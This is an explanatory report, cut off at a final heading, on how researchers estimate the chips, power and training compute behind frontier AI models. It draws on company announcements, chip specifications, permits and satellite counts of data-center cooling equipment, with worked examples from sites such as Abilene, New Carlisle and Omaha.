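# Identifying the hardware cluster behind a frontier AI training run from public evidence

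## What is being inferred, and the arithmetic behind it

Companies train the largest AI models on many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Most leading developers no longer publish which chips they used, how many, or for how long. Outside researchers therefore estimate these figures from public evidence such as satellite photographs, pollution permits, applications for grid power, chip sales, cloud contracts and executives' remarks. They usually do this to estimate a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

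Many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute of their main training stage in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which rates such figures as highly sensitive because competitors could infer a company's resources from them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Some of that drop may come from a rewritten list of indicators, but companies also withdrew specific numbers. For example, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ operations for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026 in the sample.

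The buildings are much harder to hide. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that closely packed AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. One site in Abilene, Texas, which serves the developer OpenAI, covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 construction workers in July 2025. The public can therefore learn a good deal about where the machines are, but rather little about what any of them were used for.

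Epoch AI publishes its estimates openly, SemiAnalysis sells a data center database to businesses, and independent analysts such as Vladimir Nesov post theirs on forums. Governments use such estimates to plan electricity grids and judge national competitiveness, forecasters use them to project AI progress, and some proposed international agreements would depend on checking who has enough chips to train a dangerous model. How well such checks work depends on the size of a training run, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that frontier models may now need so little compute that unmonitored clusters could train them.

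### Training runs and the machines that carry them out

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment, or token, with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

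The final training run is the one that produced the released model. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final runs.

Which operations count toward a model's total is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out one convention for the EU's AI Act, which ties legal duties to training compute thresholds. For the most powerful models, a developer counts pretraining, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It may leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. A developer can separate these categories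 using its own logs, but an outsider estimating compute from a site's cooling equipment can't, because the same chips do all of this work.

Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do many of these multiplications at once, with very fast memory beside it. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same.

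Developers link accelerators into a cluster, a group networked closely enough to work on one training run. A site is one or more neighbouring data center buildings with a common owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site's buildings are less than 10 km apart, and they may or may not be networked together. A fleet is all the accelerators a company owns or rents, wherever they are.

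Satellite images show a site, which may not match the cluster used for a training run. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) had to decide what counts as one system when they compiled the dataset of about 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They considered a single building, a single campus, a fixed radius, or any set of machines that could train a large model together. The last definition is closest to what we want to know, but applying it requires network details that public reports almost never contain, so they settled on the campus. A campus can be larger than the cluster, because some of its halls may have no fast link between them. It can also be smaller, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses.

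### Measuring chips and power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as adding 1.5 to 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. A chip's peak speed is the theoretical maximum FLOP/s its manufacturer lists, and a real training run always falls short of it.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A 16-bit format keeps more digits than an 8-bit format, and Pilz and colleagues compare the choice to writing a sum as "$15,228,349,053.84" or as "$15 billion". Less precise numbers need less memory and computation, so the same chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a peak of about 1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 2 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. Its data sheet lists double that 8-bit speed by assuming a shortcut called sparsity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* removes the doubling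 because most workloads do not benefit from sparsity.

An analyst who mixes up these figures starts with an error of a factor of two or four. Developers seldom report which format they trained in. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, so it measures capacity in that format. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speeds for their trends, partly because 8-bit training was uncommon in the early years of their data.

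To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit covers only peak speed, two fleets with the same H100e can train a model at different rates if one has better memory or networking.

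Measuring in H100e also shows how much larger a company's fleet can be than the cluster behind one training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100e. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 615,000 H100e for the fleet of xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, at the end of 2025. Treating that later fleet as the Grok 4 cluster would overstate the cluster's size about sixfold.

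News reports often confuse IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, with facility power, the peak draw of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI counts 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power across the 96 sites in its database, a ratio of about 1.3.

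Operators usually publish an average PUE for the year, but estimating capacity requires the PUE at peak, when hot weather makes the cooling work hardest. Google reported an average of 1.09 for 2025. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. A site with 1 GW of facility power would have 917 megawatts (MW) of IT power at a PUE of 1.09, 833 MW at 1.2, and 714 MW at 1.4. If an owner announces "1 GW" without specifying facility or IT power, the reader has to guess that as well as the peak PUE. Pilz and colleagues found that owners follow no common standard when reporting power. Meter readings would not resolve the ambiguity, because sites typically use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average.

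### Four links from a photograph to a training run

The inference runs through four links, each with its own evidence.

1. Evidence to megawatts. Cooling units in a satellite image, backup generators in an air permit or the size of a grid connection indicate how much power a site can use.
2. Megawatts to chips. Dividing IT power by the power that one chip needs, together with its share of the server and network around it, gives the number of chips. The analyst has to know or guess the type of chip.
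3. Chips to a developer and a model. Someone rents or owns the machines and trained something on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and the agreements for a given site are often secret.
4. Capacity to one run's compute. A cluster can perform a certain number of operations per second. The analyst estimates how much of that capacity went into one model, and for how long.

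The chip type in the second link matters a great deal. The largest site by IT power in Epoch AI's data is the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It has 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100e of computing capacity. The Abilene site has 824 MW but about 1,019,000 H100e, which is over 50% more capacity per megawatt.

Some evidence enters partway through the calculation. A chief executive may state the number of chips, which removes the need to estimate it from megawatts, and sales records show how many chips a company bought but not where it installed them. These figures are useful because errors multiply from step to step, and an independent figure can reveal one.

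### The formula

One of the two standard ways to estimate training compute is to count operations from the model's design. For each token, a language model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections, or six in all. Total compute is then about 6 × parameters × training tokens. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

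Epoch AI prefers this method when the inputs are available, because it doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran. It works well for open models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited 41 open releases and found that only two met their full requirement for disclosing final-training compute, but 37 adequately documented the size of their training data. That is often enough for an outsider to do the multiplication. Developers of closed models generally withhold both the parameter count and the number of tokens.

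The other method starts from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues expressed it as training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation rate, and the European Commission (2025) uses the same four terms. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. A developer knows how many chips its run occupied, but an outsider starts from the whole cluster and has to add a fifth term for the share of it that the run used:

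training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the cluster used × utilisation × seconds

With round numbers for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, half of it busy with one run for ten million seconds (about 116 days) at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips and their peak speed from public evidence. Chips have to be bought, housed, powered and cooled, which can leave public traces, and the data sheet lists the peak speed once the analyst knows the chip model. Usually only the company knows the share of chips used for the run, their utilisation and the run's duration. A hall of chips training one model can look the same from above as a hall of chips answering customers' questions.

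Those hidden terms can change the answer a lot. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical range of utilisation for large runs. If the run used between a quarter and all of the 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at that utilisation, the total would be between about 8 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a thirteenfold spread even though the hardware is known.

A developer that publishes its chip-hours removes most of this uncertainty. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model's documentation gives 370,000 hours of H100 time, so only utilisation has to be assumed. At 50% of the 16-bit peak, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the duration. Epoch AI labels it "speculative", meaning it could be up to about 31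 times too high or too low.

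## What developers and their suppliers say about their clusters

Companies sometimes describe their hardware in public, and a good statement can replace one or more guesses in the formula. These statements vary a lot in how much they establish about a training run.

The most useful disclosure is a technical report that gives the chip, the number of chips and the hours for a named model, as Meta's did for Llama 3, because it leaves little but utilisation to estimate. Some developers disclose only the chip. Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly, and GPT-5.3-Codex entirely, on Nvidia's GB200 hardware. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this gives the peak speed per chip but not the number of chips or the duration. Microsoft had its first GB200 racks running in October 2024, but GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so anyone who assumed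 that the newest model was trained on the newest chips would have been wrong for over a year.

Executives sometimes post about their companies' clusters, as Elon Musk has done several times about xAI's Colossus data centers. These posts can give the number of chips at a site, but they usually leave out how many were used for a given model, and for how long.

Partnership press releases mostly describe contracts. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, would supply "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. The announcement gives no chip count or site. OpenAI also tends to disclose capacity in gigawatts. Such figures help forecast a company's fleet, but they are almost no help in identifying the cluster that trained a model already released.

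Suppliers and landlords rank last as sources, although they can give precise details about a building they designed or equipped. They typically describe what a hall can hold, but the tenant decides what runs there.

Together, these statements cover only part of the world's hardware. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes a dataset compiled from papers, news articles, press releases and existing lists of supercomputers. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset captured 10 to 20% of the computing power in GPU clusters as of early 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, and under 4% for Google's TPUs. The lack of an announced cluster is therefore weak evidence that a company doesn't have one.

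### Questions to ask about a number

Before putting an announced figure into the formula, it's worth asking:

- Which chip is it? "GPU" can mean an H100 or something two and a half times as fast.
- What did the company count: chips, pairs of chips, or whole racks?
- Are the chips running, or does the company plan to install them?
- Are they in one place or several?
- Do they only train models, or do they also serve users?
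- Which model did they train, if the company names one?

The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* sorts chips into deployed, installing and announced, and lists renters separately from owners to avoid counting the same hardware twice.

### Counting Nvidia's Blackwell chips

It is hardest to tell what a company counted when its GPUs are from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Nvidia sells many of these GPUs as part of a "GB200 superchip", which combines two Blackwell GPUs with one CPU. A "GB200 NVL72" is a rack of 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. People shorten all of these names to "GB200".

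Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, announced in March 2025 that each building there could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" (Crusoe, 2025). Read literally, that means 50,000 racks, but Crusoe could have meant 50,000 superchips or GPUs.

Comparing these readings requires the speed and power use of one GPU. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops of 8-bit speed for the 72-GPU rack (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), or 10 per GPU. That figure is doubled for sparsity, so the speed without it is 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 2.5 H100e. For power, Epoch AI derives a factor of 1.74 from the rack's specifications to cover the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. With that factor, a 1,200-watt Blackwell GPU needs about 2,100 watts of IT power.

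| Reading of "50,000" | GPUs | Computing capacity | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 126,000 H100e | 104 MW |
| Superchips | 100,000 | 253,000 H100e | 209 MW |
| Racks | 3,600,000 | 9,100,000 H100e | 7,500 MW |

Crusoe put the campus at 1.2 GW across eight buildings, or 150 MW each. That is far too little power for racks, and too little for superchips as well. Only the first reading fits, since 104 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 comes to about 146 MW, close to the 150 MW per building.

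Epoch AI's rule gives the same answer. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean 50,000 individual GPUs when they write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", and it checks other sources in each case. Its figure for Abilene, about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents, works out to roughly 50,000 GPUs per building.

Journalists don't always make this check. Converge Digest (2025) reported that Abilene would host up to 50,000 NVL72 "systems" per building, which counts racks instead of GPUs and overstates the number of GPUs 72-fold.

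Microsoft's own announcements can also be ambiguous. In October 2025 Microsoft said it had delivered a cluster with "more than 4,600 NVIDIA GB300 NVL72", the successor to the GB200 rack. Verdict, a business technology site, reported this as more than 4,600 NVL72 systems, which would contain over 331,000 GPUs. Nvidia's account, Buck's *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, gives the total as 4,608 GPUs, or exactly 64 racks. If each GPU matches a GB200's 8-bit speed, the cluster has about 12,000 H100e, roughly an eighth of what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4.

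The two companies also described the cluster's purpose differently. Buck wrote that it was for OpenAI's inference (running finished models for users), while Microsoft promoted its GB300 clusters for training as well. Microsoft also said it would deploy "hundreds of thousands" of these GPUs worldwide. That was a plan for its whole fleet, but a reader could easily mistake it for the size of the one cluster that existed.

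Nvidia has added to the confusion by changing how it counts GPUs. A Blackwell GPU is a package of two dies, or separate pieces of silicon. In March 2025, according to Rev's transcript *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang said that "Blackwell is really two GPUs in one Blackwell chip" and that Nvidia would count dies from then on. Later that year he said Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI reads as 6 million dies, or 3 million packages. Nvidia went back to counting packages for its next generation, Rubin. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) explains that Nvidia first called the new rack NVL144, after its 144 dies, then renamed it NVL72.

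NVIDIA (2026) still counted in superchips in January, when it announced that Microsoft's Fairwater sites "will scale to" hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin superchips. If these pair two GPUs with one processor, as the GB200 does, then 100,000 superchips would be 200,000 GPUs or 400,000 dies. Even the State of AI Report, which attempts a careful count, says it counts GB200s as dies but also describes a rack as 72 GPUs, although a rack has 144 dies.

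### Anthropic's million Trainium2 chips

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an expanded deal with Amazon and said it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude", its family of models. This statement is unusually informative because it names the chip and refers to chips already in use, and the count is unambiguous since Trainium2 has no superchip.

The conversion to H100e is short. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference* lists 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 8-bit speed per Trainium2 chip without sparsity. An H100 has 1.979 × 10¹⁵. So:

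1.3 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 0.66 H100e per chip

1,000,000 × 0.66 ≈ 660,000 H100e

AWS also lists a speed with sparsity that is four times as high. Anyone who used it would get 2.6 million H100e.

The total agrees with figures that Ron Diamant, an Amazon engineer, gave the news site Semafor six months earlier. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports them as roughly a gigawatt of power and 1,300 exaflops, which is a million times 1.3 petaflops. This confirms which speed Amazon uses, but it isn't an independent count. Epoch AI's sales estimates for Trainium aren't independent either, because they rest mainly on Amazon's own disclosure.

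Anthropic also announced that it expects nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026, and that the agreement secures up to 5 GW in all. If a million chips draw about a gigawatt, mistaking the 5 GW for current capacity would overstate that capacity about fivefold. New capacity may explain why Epoch AI's latest figure for the New Carlisle campus alone, about 818,000 H100e, is higher than the April total for all of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips.

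It is less clear where the million chips are. In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic, was fully operational with "nearly half a million" Trainium2 chips across multiple data centers. Amazon wrote in the summary at the top of the page that Claude was already on more than a million chips, but in the main text that it expected this by the end of the year. Albergotti reported that all million were in Rainier and, citing a person familiar with the project, that Rainier was in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. But Amazon repeated the half-million figure for Rainier in its April 2026 release. The most likely explanation is that about half of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were in Rainier and the rest were elsewhere in Amazon's cloud. In that case the largest cluster had around 330,000 H100e, half the total for a million chips, spread over several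 data centers. Amazon says its network links chips across buildings, but it doesn't say how many of them have been used in a single run.

The phrase "train and serve" also doesn't specify how the chips were split between training and inference. According to Albergotti, most of the chips handled inference, and Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. He didn't give the fraction used for training. If, for illustration, 30% of the chips trained for ten hours a night, training would get an eighth of the total capacity, equivalent to about 82,000 H100e running around the clock. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with about 4.5 × 10²⁷ if all million chips had trained one model around the clock.

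Anthropic didn't say which Claude model it meant. It also trains and runs its models on Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so a given model may have been trained entirely, partly or not at all on these Trainium chips. The figure of 660,000 H100e is a reasonable estimate of one part of Anthropic's fleet in April 2026, but not of the cluster behind any particular model.

In October 2025, Amazon said that Rainier had more than five times the compute power Anthropic had used to train its previous models. Rainier had slightly under half a million Trainium2 chips, and half a million are about 330,000 H100e, so the earlier clusters would have had less than a fifth of that, or under 66,000 H100e. This assumes that Amazon compared peak 8-bit speeds, which it didn't specify. It also didn't say which models it meant.

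### Why companies announce clusters and hide runs

The people who make these statements have reasons to pick large numbers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) calls compute capacity "the currency of the AI race" and reads the April deal as a signal that Anthropic will spend heavily to keep up. Anthropic also had customers to reassure. When it announced the deal, it admitted that rapid growth had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours and promised meaningful new capacity within three months. Amazon wants to sell Trainium to other companies, and its chief executive Andy Jassy described the chips at the time as cheaper and in "hot demand". Crusoe's Abilene announcement quoted the mayor and a county judge on local jobs and tax revenue.

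None of these audiences needs to know what a particular training run used, so a developer can announce a million chips without telling its competitors how many it used for any one run. Announced figures also tend to overstate the hardware available to one run, because they may include phrases like "up to", combine several sites or count capacity that will arrive years later.

Outside attention can also make companies say less. Epoch AI cites reports that Chinese organisations became less open after American think tanks began writing about their hardware. Epoch AI now publishes its data on Chinese clusters without names and rounds the numbers to one significant figure, partly so that the owners don't remove the information it relies on.

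## Estimating a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment

Anyone can buy a satellite image of a site, count the cooling equipment around the buildings and work out roughly how much power the computers inside could draw, without relying on what the company chooses to announce. Epoch AI has published its method in detail, along with its formulas and some of its mistakes.

### Finding the site

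Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search for a data center with leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. A lead may be no more precise than a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. When browsing images doesn't work, they use AI tools to look for documents such as permits, which often give a more exact address.

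They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Finding a data center in satellite images is much harder without a lead. According to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts may not be able to pick out large data centers because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller ones may sit inside ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. Software that scans images for data centers automatically is still mostly an idea.

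### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data hall seen from above is a very large building with a flat and often pale roof, and so is a warehouse. The equipment around it makes the difference. Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- Cooling units, which stand around the building or on its roof. They look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and the fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
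- Backup generators, usually diesel. These are rectangles in a row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They have no fans on top, so an analyst can tell them from cooling units.
- A substation, where the site connects to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

If a building has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, the Federation of American Scientists advises treating it as a warehouse.

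Each feature can be misleading on its own. Substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings, and those in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may be indoors too. A substation beside a data hall may also serve another customer nearby.

### Dating the construction

Sites open in stages over months or years, so analysts need a series of images. Most of these can come free from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which photograph the same places often at about ten metres per pixel. That is too coarse to show a generator, but it shows when workers cleared the land, started a building and finished its roof. The edge of the cleared land is usually sharp enough to measure a whole campus. Epoch AI measured three sites this way, tracing their outlines in a free image browser.

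Counting fans takes much sharper images, at 30 centimetres per pixel or better. A fan 5.5 metres across is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel, but it spans about 18 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell these images. The Federation of American Scientists found that a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so researchers on a small budget must choose dates carefully.

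Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives a timeline for one Google campus in Nebraska. Land clearing began in November 2021. The researchers counted the first building as operational from April 2024, six months after its roof was complete. The second had three cooling towers in place in July 2024, and they counted it as operational from that November, when workers seemed to be finishing the last towers. The third looked almost complete in mid-May 2026, so they assumed it would open by the end of June.

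These dates are judgments about when a building looks finished, and the images don't show when its chips were switched on. Future dates have even weaker support. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will grow from 237 MW of IT power to 395 MW by July 2028, but all of that growth would come from two buildings that workers had not started in May 2026, and the evidence for them is cleared land.

Sharper images sometimes hint that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites coloured artifacts on many of the cooling fans as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured fringes. *Meta Eagle Mountain* also cites cars parked at the entrances, although the Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles a poor indicator because they show only that staff are probably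 there.

### Why cooling equipment reveals power

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so chips drawing 100 MW give off about 100 MW of heat, which has to be removed or the equipment overheats. The owner has reason to match the cooling to the expected heat, because too little would prevent some of the chips from running and far too much would waste money. The size of the cooling system is therefore a fair guide to how much power the owner expects the building to use.

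AI hardware makes this approach easier because it packs so much power into a small space. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Air can't remove heat that fast, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to equipment outside that releases it into the air.

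Operators commonly use one of two kinds of outdoor equipment:

- In an evaporative cooling tower, outside air meets warm water and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, usually stands between the tower and the water from the computer rooms.
- An air-cooled chiller also works like a refrigerator, but its fans pull outside air directly over the hot coils. It needs much less water.

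A sharp image shows a few fans, each several feet or more across, on a cooling tower and a grid of many small fans on an air-cooled chiller. At the Abilene site in Texas, Epoch AI found rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each and concluded that they were air-cooled chillers.

### From fans to megawatts

Manufacturers publish the cooling capacity of their products, but an analyst can rarely identify the product from a photograph. Epoch AI therefore collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a statistical formula that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from other features. The features it uses are the type of equipment, the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, all of which are visible from above. For air-cooled chillers, the prediction depends heavily on the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula.

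A unit's cooling capacity tends to rise with the number and size of its fans, because a unit that moves more air can carry off more heat. A bigger unit also has room for more surface area to release heat into the air.

Two further formulas turn the result into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power supplies and lights also give off heat, so the cooling system has to remove somewhat more heat than the IT equipment produces. The cooling overhead corrects for this difference. The cooling capacity should still be lower than the facility power, which also includes the electricity that runs the cooling system.

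A rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* indicates the size of this correction. The cooling system typically uses 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to IT equipment, and the rest goes to power conversion losses, lighting and other uses. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has 40 MW of other demand, of which 8 to 16 MW would be losses, lighting and other uses. The cooling system would have to remove about 108 to 116 MW of heat, so the overhead would be about 1.08 to 1.16. This is only a rough guide, since the rule describes typical consumption and the formula needs the peak.

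If an analyst estimates 110 MW of cooling from the fans and assumes an overhead of 1.1, the site has 100 MW of IT power. The facility power is then 120 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 140 MW at 1.4. Air cooling tends to raise the peak PUE because it is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

### Checking the model against a permit in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model's accuracy with a building at the Omaha site. It counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres in diameter, and reported that the model gave a total of 210.5 MW. It compared this with an air pollution permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute.

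The comparison requires converting water flow into heat. Engineers rate cooling towers in "tower tons". By convention, one tower ton corresponds to 3 gallons per minute and to 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, which is 4,396 watts. So:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, the permit's flow is for twice as many towers. A draft of the permit by the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, and each cell has a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. All 28 cells together make 144,480. For one building with seven towers, the calculation should be:

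14 × 5,160 = 72,240 gallons per minute

72,240 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 105.9 MW

Either the 210.5 MW is the model's figure for both buildings, and the match is real but the description is wrong, or the model overestimated one building by a factor of two. The first is more likely, because Epoch AI's record for the site lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. A cooling capacity of 106 MW per building would be plausible for that load, but 210 MW would be over two and a half times the power of the computers it cools.

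Even 106 MW is somewhat high. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a building with 79 MW of IT power has 95 MW of facility power, and its cooling capacity should fall between the two. The definition of a tower ton may explain the difference. A tower ton is 25% larger than the refrigeration ton of 12,000 BTU per hour, to allow for the heat that chillers themselves produce. Without that allowance, the seven towers come to about 85 MW, which is within the expected range.

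The permit is also an indirect check, because it gives the flow of water, not the heat removed. Converting flow to heat assumes that the tower cools the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit. If the real drop were 12 degrees, the same flow would remove 20% more heat.

An analyst searching for Google's name could easily have missed the permit. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's public notice, which appears to be for the same permit, lists the operator as Westwood Solutions LLC and includes a street address. Such a document is much easier to find if the analyst already knows the site's location from satellite images.

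### How large the errors are

Epoch AI checked the model at sites where it had another figure, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those reference values. Epoch AI describes the estimates as near-perfect in two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it partly on the same reference data, and a model usually does better on the cases used to adjust it than on new ones. The largest error was higher before this tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so agreement doesn't prove that both figures are right.

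A more useful figure for a new site is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the model gives 100 MW, there is about an 80% chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW. This range does not include the uncertainty added by any guess about the chips.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the estimate could be off by as much as a factor of two in either direction. The same unit can remove different amounts of heat depending on conditions such as the temperature of the water and of the outside air. A photograph doesn't show these conditions or, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, how fast the fans turn. Epoch AI, however, has not seen twofold errors in practice.

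It helps to have several kinds of evidence. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI found six sources on power capacity, some of them direct reports and others based on its cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, close to the 150 MW per building implied by Crusoe's announcement. Relying on the highest figure alone would have given an estimate 29% above 147 MW.

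### Equipment that the model misreads or can't see

The largest published mistake came from confusing two types of cooling equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, more than Amazon's entire New Carlisle campus uses at its peak. Epoch AI recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Evaporating water removes much more heat than blowing dry air with the same fans, so a cooling tower formula greatly overstates the capacity of dry equipment.

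They caught this error because the answer was absurd. If they had misidentified only some of the units at a site, the total might have looked reasonable. An analyst therefore has to identify the type of equipment before counting it, and may need a low-angle photograph or a permit to do so. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones for this.

Estimating power from cooling fans currently works less well for Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI hardware, because its standard data center has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Its researchers expect the design to become less practical as power per rack increases. They can still recognise an Amazon building by its shape, as they did in Mississippi, and look for its power capacity in other records.

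### How much of the world's AI hardware the images cover

Epoch AI estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The researchers calculate this share by comparing the sites they have found with a world total estimated from chip sales.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The database now has 96 sites, most of them still American. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, accepts smaller ones abroad, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024.

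The database is probably missing many sites below 100 MW. Based on the power and speed of Blackwell GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 H100e, about the size of the one behind Grok 4, needs only about 83 MW of IT power. A developer could train a model on that scale at a site missing from the database, so the only suitable site an analyst finds for a company may not be the right one.

### Heim and Pilz's doubts

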